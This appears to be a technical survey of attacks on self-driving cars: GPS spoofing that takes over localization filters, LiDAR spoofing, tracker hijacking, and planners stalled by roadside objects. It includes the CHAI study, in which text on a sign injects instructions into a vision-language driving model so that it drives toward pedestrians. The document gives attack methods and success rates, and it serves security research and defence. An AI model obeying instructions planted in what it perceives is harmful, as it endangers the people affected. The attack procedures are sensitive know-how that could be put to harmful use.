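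In Baidu's Apollo system, five LiDAR positions arrive for every satellite position. If the LiDAR positions are correct and each also has a gain of 0.2, each removes a fifth of the remaining error, so five leave 0.8⁵, or 33%, of it. The first spoofed satellite position moves the estimate by 0.08 m, and the LiDAR positions reduce this error to 0.026 m. The next spoofed position raises it to 0.106 m, and the LiDAR positions reduce it to 0.035 m. However long the attacker continues, the error never exceeds 0.12 m.

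This protection depends on the LiDAR's reported uncertainty. Suppose the LiDAR matching becomes unreliable and reports a typical error of 1 m, while the prediction's typical error doubles to 0.2 m. The satellite gain rises to 0.5, and the LiDAR gain falls to 0.04. The test now accepts a satellite residual of 0.5 m, which moves the estimate by 0.25 m, and five LiDAR positions remove only 18% of the accumulated error. By the sixth satellite update, the estimate is wrong by 0.97 m.

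If the LiDAR then recovers and reports its usual 0.2 m error, the correct position it measures is too far from the false estimate to pass the test. The filter rejects the LiDAR measurements and keeps accepting the spoofed ones.

### FusionRipper

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, USENIX Security 2020) found this failure in Apollo's localization software and called it the take-over effect. Until then, researchers had generally believed that combining sensors could defeat GPS spoofing in practice.

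To find the largest error an attacker could cause, they searched for the best spoofed positions in ten-second windows of recorded sensor data. On artificial data without noise, the error never exceeded 0.076 m. On a real four-minute recording, the error stayed below the 0.895 m needed to leave a local road in 76% of the windows. But it exceeded 2 m in 14% of the windows, and in all of these it grew exponentially, faster than in the simple example above.

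The vulnerable windows were mostly those in which the filter's own uncertainty or the LiDAR's was high. Ordinary sensor noise and matching errors cause such moments, and an attacker outside the car can neither see nor easily produce them. Shen and colleagues therefore designed an attack called FusionRipper, in which the attacker follows the car and waits for one:

1. The attacker adds a constant sideways offset d to the car's satellite positions and watches how the car moves. A deviation of 0.295 m, enough to touch the lane line on a local road, suggests that the filter has become vulnerable.
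2. The attacker then increases the offset exponentially, to d × fⁱ at step i, where f is greater than 1.

The car moves in the opposite direction to the false offset. If the filter places a centred car 0.9 m to the right of the lane centre, the controller steers it 0.9 m to the left to compensate.

The researchers tested the attack on six recorded drives, four on local roads and two on highways. One came from Apollo and five from KAIST Complex Urban, a public dataset. Among the suitable local KAIST recordings, they chose the three in which the filter was most confident. The KAIST data had no map for LiDAR matching, so they gave the filter the true positions instead, which should have made the attack harder.

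An attempt succeeded if the position error became large enough within two minutes. Leaving the road required an error of 0.895 m on local roads and 1.945 m on highways, while entering the oncoming lane required 2.405 m on local roads and 2.855 m on highways.

| Attack | Data | Leaving the road | Entering the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper, best settings for each recording | Lowest of six recordings | 97% | 91% |
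| FusionRipper, settings chosen from other recordings | Average of five recordings | 84% | 81% |
| First stage only | Apollo recording | 14% | 7% |
| Second stage only | Apollo recording | 10% | 5% |
| Random offsets | Apollo recording | 4% | 0.2% |

The second row is more realistic than the first because the researchers didn't use the test recording to choose its settings. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average.

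FusionRipper also succeeded every time on two other Kalman filters, designed for general robotics. This is weak evidence about cars, because random offsets alone caused off-road deviations with those filters in more than 95% of attempts. Without an attack, their position errors were more than a metre, compared with 0.054 m for Apollo's filter.

When the researchers added the steering response to the Apollo recording, the attack's success rates fell only slightly, to 97% and 94%. In a driving simulator, a car driven by the complete Apollo system hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. The researchers did not broadcast false GPS signals to a real car. The attack assumes that the attacker can control the position the receiver reports without making it look unusually uncertain, and can track the car precisely, for example from another self-driving car. Tripling the expected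 errors in position and reported uncertainty lowered the success rates to 84% and 74%.

*The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) challenged a 2020 study by Shen and colleagues, which had found no strong link between inertial measurements and take-overs. Zhang's team found that acceleration increases the filter's gain for satellite positions, and that a fast or accelerating car is easier to mislead. An attacker can see when a car accelerates, so they don't need to probe the filter first. With simulated errors in the attacker's aim, attacks timed to acceleration moved the estimated position off the road in 82% of attempts, compared with 59.5% for FusionRipper, and into the oncoming lane in 73.5%, compared with 45.5%.

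They also tested a real vehicle running Apollo at 1 to 4 m/s, and it struck the kerb. For legal reasons, they inserted the false positions into the vehicle's data instead of transmitting them. The test therefore shows how a real car responds to false satellite positions, but not how easily an attacker could produce them on the road.

*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) describes a rule in the drone autopilot PX4 that treats prolonged rejection of a sensor as a sign of spoofing or a fault. During a take-over, the filter keeps rejecting correct LiDAR data, so a similar rule could raise an alarm but would identify the wrong sensor as the source.

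### Attacks on LiDAR map matching

An attacker can also falsify the LiDAR position that would normally correct the satellite error. Scan matching is hardest to disturb where there are distinct surfaces on all sides. Beside a long smooth wall, a scan fixes the car's distance from the wall but not its position along it, because sliding the scan along the wall barely changes the fit. The position along the wall then depends on a few other surfaces, and if they all lie in one direction, a single laser spoofer can alter the LiDAR returns from all of them at once.

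Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, developed a score that finds such places along a route. (SLAM stands for "simultaneous localization and mapping", in which a vehicle builds its map as it drives.) In simulations, a spoofer placed with the help of the score caused an average error of 14.1 m by removing points, compared with 1.1 m for random placement. The researchers then drove a ground vehicle with a LiDAR past a real spoofer and measured the error in its computed path:

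| Localization algorithm | Reference for matching | Error when removing points | Error when injecting a false wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | Map built while driving | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | Map built while driving | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | Stored map | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

Injection had worked better in the simulations, but the real spoofer could inject false points into only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 scan lines. The vehicle relied on LiDAR alone, without satellite or inertial data. To make vulnerability vary more along the route, the researchers had also limited the LiDAR's range to 50 m, which left fewer surfaces to match.

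Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DisorientLiDAR*, hid surfaces without a laser by hanging up black fabric that absorbs the LiDAR's near-infrared light. They first used copies of three scan-matching neural networks to find the roadside regions each network relied on most. An attacker would need the same knowledge of the target's software.

In a test on the researchers' own vehicle, covering one region raised the GeoTransformer network's error from 0.13 m to 5.95 m for a single pair of scans. The network treated the scans as if the vehicle had hardly moved between them. The pair was chosen because the matching was vulnerable there, and inertial sensors would have contradicted the motion estimate. In tests on public recordings, GeoTransformer resisted the attack better than the other two networks.

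The effect was smaller when satellite and inertial data were available. Lao and colleagues deleted six regions from LiDAR data at a crossroads and gave the result to Autoware, whose matching method doesn't use a neural network. The position error grew from 0.28 m to 0.5 m at the next match, and the heading error grew from 1.8° to 2.9°. After the vehicle left the area, GPS gradually corrected its path.

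The attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* (March 2026) also works where there are many distinct surfaces. It injects a false flat wall or corner that pulls the match in one direction, and moves the wall back and forth. Matching programs ignore pairs of points farther apart than a set limit. The position error was largest when the wall moved almost exactly that limit between scans. The most damaging change was therefore about the largest that the program would accept, as with the Kalman filter's test.

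In simulations with spoofers at 100 places along each of three routes, this attack caused an error of at least 3 m in 87.2% of cases, compared with 22.8% for a stationary wall. Two of the three algorithms tested also used inertial data, but this did not prevent the attack. In an indoor test with a real spoofer, LiDAR and inertial sensor, the attack succeeded in close to 100% of runs, but these runs processed recorded data 100 times with different random settings and were not 100 separate attacks. The test also used a VLP-16 LiDAR, the model on which Sato and colleagues had been able to inject chosen shapes.

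### The inertial check

*D-SLAMSpoof* also proposes a defence, ISD-SLAM, which keeps the inertial data separate so that they can contradict the LiDAR position. A spoofer can change the point cloud but not the forces on the vehicle. ISD-SLAM calculates the vehicle's direction and speed twice, once from successive LiDAR positions and once from dead reckoning, and combines the differences into one number:

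D = w₁ × (direction error) + w₂ × (speed error).

If D exceeds a threshold, the program discards the LiDAR position and relies on dead reckoning. When the attack ends, it restarts the LiDAR matching and joins the new path to the old one. On two simulated test routes, 96% of the program's detections were correct, and it found 97% of the errors caused by spoofing.

Dead reckoning can replace the LiDAR only briefly. If an accelerometer reads 0.02 m/s² too high and nothing corrects it, the position error after t seconds is ½ × 0.02 × t² meters, or 1 m after 10 seconds and 4 m after 20. Wheel sensors can slow this growth, but they don't provide an absolute position.

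The check is also better suited to sudden errors than to slow ones. An estimate that drifts 0.9 m sideways over 30 seconds moves at 0.03 m/s, which changes the apparent direction of a car travelling at 15 m/s by about 0.1°. Ordinary noise could hide this change. The researchers tuned the weights and threshold in simulation, and they acknowledge that good values are hard to find for an unknown route.

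### A correctly sensed world in the wrong place

The car's sensors measure where objects are relative to the car. To place an object on the map, the software adds the object's relative position r to the car's estimated position. If the car is at p but the estimate is p + δ, the object appears at p + δ + r instead of p + r. The error δ is the same for every object, so it cancels out in the distance between any two of them.

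Suppose the car is in the centre of a 3.6 m wide lane, but its localization places it 0.9 m too far right. It detects another car straight ahead, also centred in the lane. Camera and LiDAR agree on the distance, and the track is smooth. But on the map, the detected car appears 0.9 m to the right of the lane centre, with its right side touching the line. Every other detected vehicle shifts by the same amount, while the lanes stay in place because they come from the map.

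A heading error rotates the scene around the car, so the displacement grows with distance. The 2.9° error in the Autoware test would displace an object 30 m away by 1.5 m and one 60 m away by 3 m, although the distances between objects would still be correct.

The contradiction appears only when the car compares what it senses with the map. In the example, a camera would detect the real lane lines 0.9 m from where the map places them. Shen and colleagues found that neither Apollo nor Autoware made this comparison at the time. Apollo used detected lane lines only to calibrate its camera, and Autoware didn't use them at all. Apollo's perception software reported obstacles, and only localization determined whether the car was in its lane.

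Comparing detected lane lines with the map can still miss some position errors. On a road with several equally wide lanes, the detected lines also match the map when the position is off sideways by exactly one lane width. An error along a straight road also leaves the lane lines matching, but a car that believes it is 5 m behind its true position will stop 5 m past the stop line.

### Corrupted motion correction

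A false path can also distort the measured shapes of objects. A car travelling at 30 m/s moves 1.5 m during a 0.05-second LiDAR scan. Software corrects for this by using the car's estimated path to move each point to where the LiDAR would have measured it at one common moment. If the error in the path changes during the scan, points from the same object no longer line up.

*Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2021) tested how much changing the vehicle path used to correct LiDAR scans for motion affects object detection. In recorded scenes from nuScenes, the researchers changed this path by no more than 10 cm in any direction, optimising the changes in a white-box attack on the LiDAR detector PointRCNN. Without an attack, PointRCNN's precision score for the easiest cars was 47.4.

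| Change to the path | Optimised | Random noise of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Position and rotation | 0.2 | 5.7 |

Random noise caused most of the fall, so the detector was highly sensitive to path errors even without an attacker. The changes also worked on a second detector that Li and colleagues had not optimised them for. When they changed both position and rotation, its score fell from 80 to 45 for cars and from 67 to 19 for pedestrians.

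The researchers carried out this attack digitally, without spoofing a satellite receiver. They changed the path at 100 points within each scan and, because of how nuScenes is labelled, assumed that a scan takes 0.5 seconds instead of the real 0.05. Apollo receives only one satellite position a second and uses inertial sensors in between, so an attacker could hardly control its path that finely. A smooth change to position would be easier to produce and lowered PointRCNN's score almost as much, to 12.5, but no one has tested whether GPS spoofing could cause even that within a real scan.

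## How a false scene model reaches braking and steering

A false object, lane or position does harm only if it changes how the car brakes or steers. Before an error reaches the brakes or steering, it passes through fusion, tracking, prediction and planning, and each stage can filter it out or make it larger.

### From phantom car to hard braking

In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues trace these errors with a diagram called the System Error Propagation Graph. Its nodes are attacks, errors inside the software and physical results such as a collision. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can cause the second if the arrow's condition is met. Most nodes have ratings, including precision (how well the attacker controls the error), continuity (how steadily it appears from frame to frame) and distance from the car.

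In their main example, an attacker spoofs the LiDAR to create a phantom car ahead of the victim. The phantom must meet a condition at every stage:

| Stage | Condition for the error to continue |
|---|---|
| Detection | The false points look enough like a car for the LiDAR detector to report one |
| Fusion | The LiDAR detection outweighs the camera, which shows an empty road |
| Tracking | The phantom moves and appears in several frames, though not necessarily all |
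| Prediction | The track is steady, and the phantom's position changes over time |
| Planning | The phantom's predicted path conflicts with the car's own path |
| Hard braking | The conflict is close enough to need an immediate response |

Under the graph's rules, a prediction error requires high continuity, and an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames rates medium at most. A tracker can still help such an attack, because it fills in missed detections and so can turn an intermittent phantom object into a steady track.

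An attacker can cause hard braking most directly by placing the phantom right in front of the car. This is difficult because a real car less than 5 m away returns a dense cloud of points, which the spoofer would have to imitate. Zhang and colleagues consider it more feasible to keep the phantom farther away and move it so that the predictor forecasts a collision.

Suppose the victim drives at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and the phantom keeps pace 20 m ahead. The attacker then moves the false points closer by 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36 cm in five successive frames, at ten frames a second. The phantom is now only 1 m closer, but a real car braking at 8 m/s² would have produced the same measurements. If the predictor assumes that the braking will continue, the phantom's position after a further T seconds differs from that of a car keeping its speed by

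1 + 4T + ½ × 8T² metres,

where 4 m/s is the speed the phantom seems to have lost so far. After 1.5 seconds the difference is 16 m. The phantom is predicted to stop 29 m ahead of the victim's present position, so the victim has to brake at 4.8 m/s² immediately, or at 6.7 m/s² if it takes half a second to respond. No sensor has measured anything closer than 19 m.

A real tracker smooths its measurements, so the attacker would probably need more than five frames. Hallyburton and colleagues produced similar false motion over two seconds by moving LiDAR points in line with a real car.

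The graph shows which conditions an attack must meet, but not how likely it is to meet them. Two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. When 15 security researchers reviewed the graphs, only 53% approved of how they represent uncertainty. The fusion condition has also had little testing. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that Zhang and colleagues examined, researchers had evaluated only four against sensor fusion.

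### How delays affect braking

At 60 km/h, a car covers 1.67 m in each 0.1-second frame. If it first detects a stationary obstacle 20 m ahead, it will reach the obstacle in 1.2 seconds unless it slows down. Stopping from speed v within distance d requires a constant deceleration of

a = v²/(2d) = 16.7²/(2 × 20) ≈ 6.9 m/s².

That is already very hard braking. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, use 6 m/s² as a vehicle's maximum deceleration. The table shows what happens if tracking, planning or the brakes themselves add a delay:

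| Delay after detection at 20 m | Distance left | Deceleration needed to stop | Impact speed when braking at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m | 6.9 m/s² | 22 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 16.7 m | 8.3 m/s² | 32 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 11.7 m | 11.9 m/s² | 42 km/h |

A removal attack can end before the collision and still cause it. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 23 m to stop from 60 km/h, so if an obstacle stays hidden until the car is closer than that, the car will hit it even if every later frame is correct. If the obstacle was in the scene model when the attack began, the attacker also has to make the tracker drop it.

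### Tracker hijacking

Trackers tolerate missed detections. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommendation that, with a camera running at 30 frames a second, the tracker should confirm a new object after six frames and delete a track after 60 frames without a matching detection. An attack that only hides a tracked car must therefore succeed in every frame for two seconds. If it fooled the detector in 98% of frames, and each frame were independent, it would succeed in 60 successive frames only about 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰).

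Jia and colleagues found that moving a detection takes far fewer frames than deleting a track. Their attack, tracker hijacking, works as follows:

1. A pattern on the target car suppresses the detector's correct box and creates a similar box slightly to one side.
2. The false box is close enough to the expected position for the tracker to match it with the car's existing track.
3. The tracker interprets the shift as movement and gives the track a false sideways velocity.
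4. The attack stops and the correct box returns, but the track has moved too far away to match it.

The attacker chooses the largest shift that the tracker will accept, as a satellite navigation spoofer stays just within the limit of a Kalman filter's test. At 30 frames a second, a 10 cm shift between two frames is a velocity of 3 m/s. If the tracker adopts half of that velocity, the track will drift 3 m in two seconds, almost the width of a lane.

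The false track can last for those two seconds because the tracker treats the missing detections as a temporary gap. The real car gets its own track only after the detector has found it in six frames, which takes 0.2 seconds.

Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 short clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a public set of driving videos. In ten clips, they tried to make a parked car appear to move into the road, which could cause sudden braking. In the other ten, they tried to make a car ahead appear to leave the road, which could cause a crash. The attack needed two to three altered frames on average. With three, it succeeded nearly every time, while an attack that only hid the car succeeded at most 25% of the time. A single altered frame was enough in 30% to 50% of cases, depending on how much the tracker relied on new detections.

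An attack succeeded in these tests if the correct detection no longer matched any existing track when the attack ended. Jia and colleagues altered recorded images rather than driving a car, so they didn't measure braking or collisions. The two-second figure also depends on the recommended setting. Another setting they tested deletes a track after five frames, which would limit the false track to 0.17 seconds.

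Making a car ahead disappear for 0.2 seconds would rarely cause a crash by itself, because two cars driving at similar speeds hardly get closer in that time. An attacker can do more harm by moving the car's track away and then continuing to hide the real car, because the tracker's two-second memory then preserves the false track instead of the real car's position.

The attack assumed a self-driving car that tracks objects with a camera alone. A LiDAR detector would still report the tracked car in its true position, and the fusion program might use that position to correct the track. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists several later attacks on trackers, including a physical one called ControlLoc.

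An attacker may be able to break a track without moving the object. Apollo and Autoware both use an object's type when they match detections to tracks. In a digital test, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker they used started a new track for the motorcycle and discarded the car's. The new track was too short for the predictor to use, so the car temporarily had no predicted path. They showed this in a single scene, and the result depends on the tracker.

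### A parked car that seems about to move

In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) placed pieces of cardboard near a parked car, which made it appear about to drive into another car's path.

The cardboard adds LiDAR points that change the parked car's apparent shape. The detector still finds the car, but draws its box up to about a metre out of place or turned in the wrong direction. After tracking, these errors reach the predictor as apparent movement of the car.

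Lou and colleagues first tested which of the predictor's five input frames mattered most. Without an attack, the parked car's predicted path was on average 6.3 m from the other car's planned path. Changing the newest frame reduced this distance to 2.7 m for the predictor Trajectron++ and 3.9 m for another, AgentFormer. Changing any one of the older frames had much less effect. The attacker can therefore choose cardboard positions that distort the box when the victim reaches a single point on the road. This also makes the attack less dependent on the victim's speed.

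The search program first looks for errors in the box that would make the two paths cross, averaging over different speeds. It then looks for places near the parked car where cardboard would produce those errors. The attacker needs to know the victim's detector, tracker and predictor.

On 100 nuScenes scenes with simulated objects, the attack reached a "collision rate" of 63%, which is how often the parked car's predicted path crossed the victim's planned path, not how often cars crashed. With a smaller search, the rate was 40%, and more than half of the victim's 400 new plans contained sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change.

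For the physical test, Lou and colleagues mounted two A3 pieces of cardboard on tripods beside a parked Tesla. They drove past in a car with a LiDAR, recorded its data and ran the driving software on it afterwards. They counted a trial as successful if the planned path changed by more than 1 m on average.

| Arrangement | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Optimised positions, 5 km/h | 9 of 10 |
| Optimised positions, 10 km/h | 9 of 10 |
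| Random positions | 0 of 10 |
| Optimised positions, cardboard moved by 10 cm | 3 of 5 |
| Optimised positions, cardboard moved by 30 cm | 1 of 5 |
| Optimised positions, victim 1 m farther left or right | 5 of 10 |

Placing cardboard at random near a car isn't enough to cause the error, so the attack needs fairly exact placement. The tests covered only low speeds. Because the software never controlled the car, the tests also don't show whether later frames would have corrected the plan before the car braked hard.

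Checks on the object's motion caught only some of the attacks. PercepGuard, which checks for boxes that move or change shape abnormally, flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. A check for impossible changes of heading, which Lou and colleagues designed for this attack, flagged 178.

Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo might not be vulnerable to this attack. It smooths an object's path before predicting and may make no prediction for slow or stationary objects, such as parked cars. It also uses its neural predictor only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. Otherwise, its predictions mostly follow the lanes.

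A false estimate of the car's own position can also cause prediction errors. If the error grows by 10 cm per frame, every detected object appears to move an extra 10 cm per frame on the map. When Zhang and colleagues added errors of less than 1 m to a car's position in a recorded scene, Trajectron++ predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards that car, even though the detector and tracker were working correctly.

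### Planners that stop for objects beside the road

A planner can also make a bad decision from a true scene model. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for harmless objects that would make a self-driving car stop or give up a manoeuvre. Their program, PlanFuzz, adds objects to recorded driving situations, keeps them where they shouldn't affect the car, and repeatedly moves them towards arrangements that come closer to changing the plan.

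PlanFuzz found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could prevent a necessary lane change, and one could cause an emergency stop. Wan and colleagues attribute eight to overly cautious rules and the other to a probable programming error.

One flaw follows from simple arithmetic. Apollo 5.0 keeps 0.4 m away from stationary objects on each side. If two boxes stand just outside a lane 2.7 m wide, the minimum for a city street, the planner calculates the available width as

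2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 m.

Apollo's default car is 2.11 m wide, so the planner treats the empty lane as blocked. Autoware keeps a distance of 1.2 m, which makes it vulnerable on wider roads or when boxes are farther from the lane.

In a simulation, a car driven by Autoware stopped about 10 m before two boxes beside the road and was still there 30 minutes later. Wan and colleagues confirmed from the code that the car would never continue. For a physical test, a person drove a Lincoln MKZ with a LiDAR past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin, and the researchers ran Autoware on the recordings. In every frame, Autoware detected both objects correctly and its planner decided to stop.

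Two bicycles parked near a junction had a similar effect on Apollo in simulation. At a four-way stop, Apollo waits for road users who arrived first. It counted any bicycle within 5 m of a lane's centre as one of them, so it waited for the parked bicycles indefinitely.

The sensor data are correct in these stops, so better sensors or a check that the sensors agree wouldn't prevent them. Reducing the safety distance would remove some of the flaws but might let the car pass too close to people or real obstacles. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the distance to the car's speed, since a slow car needs less room.

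These flaws may also make injection attacks easier. Zhang and colleagues propose that an attacker could stop a car by placing phantom objects beside the road, without having to create a convincing phantom directly in front of it. They did not test this combination.

### Why many detector failures cause no crash

Wang and colleagues tested whether five published attacks on stop signs would make a car drive past the stop line. They printed the altered signs and filmed them beside a real road from 45 m to 4 m away. They measured how often four detectors found each sign in nine distance bands, and used these rates in a driving simulator. The simulated car used a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and controls partly based on OpenPilot.

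Each attack was run ten times at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The car never drove past the stop line, although the attacks had average success rates of up to 71.2% against the detectors.

The average hides where the failures occurred. These are the results for the attack with the 71.2% rate, RP2 on the detector YOLO v2:

| Distance | Unaltered sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
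| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

Beyond 20 m, YOLO v2 almost never detected the altered or the unaltered sign, but all those misses counted as successes for the attack. By the same calculation, the unaltered sign would have an "attack success rate" of 66.4%. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The pattern worked best at 4 to 5 m, where a car travelling at 25 mph is already too close to stop in time.

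The other attacks also failed to hide the sign before the car had to brake. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 m to stop. Between 15 and 20 m, the detector YOLO v3 still found the sign altered by SIB in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had registered it in time. Commercial cars that keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it would be even harder to fool.

However, the simulation probably overstates how hard it is to hide a sign, because it modeled misses in each frame as independent. On a real road, misses tend to occur in consecutive frames.

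The result also depends on the tracker settings and how hard the car brakes. In a further test at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues used gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², which requires a longer stopping distance. An attack called FTE, which had caused no violations in the main test, made the car pass the stop line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. With braking at 6 m/s², it caused no violations with either tracker's settings.

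The researchers then redesigned the attacks. Earlier methods had given equal weight to every size at which a sign might appear in the image. But a sign's size in the image, s, is inversely proportional to its distance. A car approaching at constant speed therefore records a number of frames at each size that is proportional to

1/s².

The car's camera records small, distant signs for much longer than large, nearby ones. The new method, SysAdv, uses this distribution of sign sizes and focuses on the range between where the detector can first find the sign and where the car must start braking.

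SysAdv raised the rate of stop-line violations by about 70 percentage points on average. For FTE on YOLO v5, violations rose from 0% to 100% at 35 mph, but only to 10% at 25 mph. The average success rate against the detector rose much less, from 41% to 62.3%, because most of the improvement came where it could affect the car.

Detector failures can also cause crashes without such a redesign. In the same simulator, an existing attack that uses a printed T-shirt to hide a pedestrian caused collisions in about 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. SysAdv raised this to about 82%. MSF-ADV, which hid an object from both detectors in every frame, caused a collision in every simulated run.

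The low crash rates therefore show only that a detector's average failure rate doesn't predict what the car will do. An attacker who accounts for braking distance and tracking can still make detector failures affect how the car brakes or steers. Using several LiDAR scans doesn't always protect the car either, since detectors that did so in the *ATLAS* tests often accepted more phantoms.

### Networks that perceive and plan together

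Newer driving systems that use one network to turn sensor data into a plan may also output detections and a map, which people can inspect to understand the plan. But if the plan, detections and map all come from the same features, their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct.

The network computes features from the sensor data and uses those same features to calculate detections, a map and a plan. If an attack makes the features close to those of an empty road, the detections will show no car, the map will show free space and the plan will be to drive on. Comparing these outputs reveals no conflict because they all come from the same altered features. Comparing the distances from two sensors also reveals no conflict if an attacker shifts both by the same amount.

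Not every attack would have this effect. If z′ doesn't resemble the features of any real scene, the outputs may contradict one another. The plan may also remain correct when a detection is wrong, because the planner can use features that the detector ignores. But Li and colleagues warn that weaknesses in a shared image encoder, which turns images into features, can spread to every system that uses it.

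A network without a separate tracker has no fixed number of frames after which it confirms or deletes an object, so it is harder to predict how long an error must last.

Vision-language models, which process images and text, add another weakness because they can treat the words on a sign as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested such signs on DriveLM, a driving system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images, covering what is present, what will happen next and what the car should do.

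In the test scenes, the car was waiting at a crossing while pedestrians walked in front of it. The correct decision was to keep braking, and the attacker wanted the car to drive. Plain signs did not always work. A sign saying "Go Onward" and another saying "Proceed" did not change the model's decision to brake, but the "Proceed" sign made it choose to drive after the researchers changed the sign's colours.

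CHAI searches for effective signs automatically. A language model suggests short phrases, and CHAI adds them to several images and records how the target model responds. It then searches for the best combination of phrase, text colour and background colour. The attacker must know the target model's task and instructions and be able to send it test images, but doesn't need its weights.

Burbano and colleagues tested the finished signs on images that the search had not used:

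| Model used in DriveLM | Chose to drive without a sign | Chose to drive with a CHAI sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 33% | 51% |

The sign had a large effect on GPT-4o. It raised InternVL's rate of dangerous choices by only 18 percentage points, because InternVL often made the dangerous choice without the sign. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new images to its better text recognition. A newer model that reads text better won't necessarily be more resistant to the attack, unless it also distinguishes a sign's text from its own instructions.

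As with the boxes beside the road, the sensors can be entirely correct. The sign exists, the camera records its text accurately, and a LiDAR would detect a flat board. The error is letting the text control the car.

A separate program could compare DriveLM's answers about the scene with its driving decision, and reject a decision to drive if the answers report pedestrians ahead. This check would fail if the answers also left out the pedestrians, because they would then agree with the false plan. Burbano and colleagues counted how often the model chose the attacker's action, not whether it described the scene correctly, so their 82% success rate doesn't show whether the check would have caught the error.

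The DriveLM test also used still images and was not closed-loop. Burbano and colleagues ran a closed-loop simulation, but of a drone choosing where to land. They also put printed signs in front of a robotic vehicle whose model chose between actions such as continuing and stopping, and the attack succeeded at least 87% of the time. Neither test shows how a full-size car with an end-to-end driving network would behave in traffic.

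In traffic, the model would have to make the wrong choice repeatedly. Suppose it decides twice a second and the car accelerates from rest at 2 m/s². One wrong decision moves the car 25 cm before the next decision can stop it, while four in a row move it 4 m, far enough to enter the crossing. If each decision were independent and the sign worked 82% of the time, the chance of four wrong decisions in a row would be 0.82⁴, or about 45%. But successive images of the same crossing are very similar, so the true probability could be much higher if the sign works in that scene, and close to zero if it doesn't.

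## Checks for contradiction and their limits

Most defences against a false scene model look for inconsistencies. Some protect a single sensor or function, such as pulse fingerprinting in LiDARs, the detector for projected phantoms and the inertial check in ISD-SLAM. Others make broader comparisons, for example between an object's type and how it moves. A check's detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that do. Both can change greatly when an attacker designs the attack with the check in mind.

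### Points and the path of the laser

A solid car blocks laser pulses, so a LiDAR should record few points behind it. Spoofed cars often break this rule. About 60 false points were enough to make detectors report a car close ahead, where a real one returns about 2,000, and most pulses pass through the gaps. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* uses this difference in its defence, CARLO, which works in two steps:

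1. A quick test looks at all the points in the direction of a detected car and calculates the share that lie behind it. A very low share means the car is real, and a very high one means it is false.
2. For unclear cases, a slower test divides the car's box into 25 cm cells and calculates how many of them laser pulses have crossed.

On KITTI recordings, CARLO caught about 95% of the false cars and reduced the attack's average success rate from around 80% to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the objects it rejected were false, but that share depends on how many false cars the researchers added to the recordings, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. On ordinary roads, where false cars are very rare, most of the objects it rejects could be real.

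The researchers also tried an adaptive attack meant to shrink the detected box so it would contain less empty space. The attack failed, but it moved all the false points together and could barely change the size of the box. Frustum attacks, which hide the false points behind a real car, later got past CARLO almost every time.

CARLO also performed poorly on other recordings. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tested it on nuScenes data, where it flagged 47% of normal frames and about the same share of attacked ones. Part of the difference may come from counting frames instead of objects. If a program wrongly flags 3% of real objects and each frame contains 20 of them, it will flag at least one object in about 46% of normal frames.

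### Successive frames

Cho and colleagues' own defence, ADoPT, compares each new LiDAR scan with the previous ten. It predicts where the earlier points should be now, adds them to the new scan and groups points that are close together. If a group contains only new points, ADoPT treats it as a possible attack because no earlier points match it. The table shows the results for false objects of up to 200 points, including those for 3D-TC2, an earlier program that compares detected boxes with predicted motion.

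| Defence | Normal frames flagged | False cars detected | False cyclists detected | False pedestrians detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2 | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

The 3D-TC2 result for cars agrees with the 98% reported in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021), which introduced the program. ADoPT's detection rate fell to 85.4% and its false-alarm rate rose to 9.3% for false cars with 64 points or fewer.

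These rates are probably optimistic. Cho and colleagues chose different settings for the two kinds of attack, but on the road there would be no way to know which kind to expect. They also tested only objects injected into a single frame. If ADoPT misses a phantom when it first appears, the false points become part of the history it checks later scans against.

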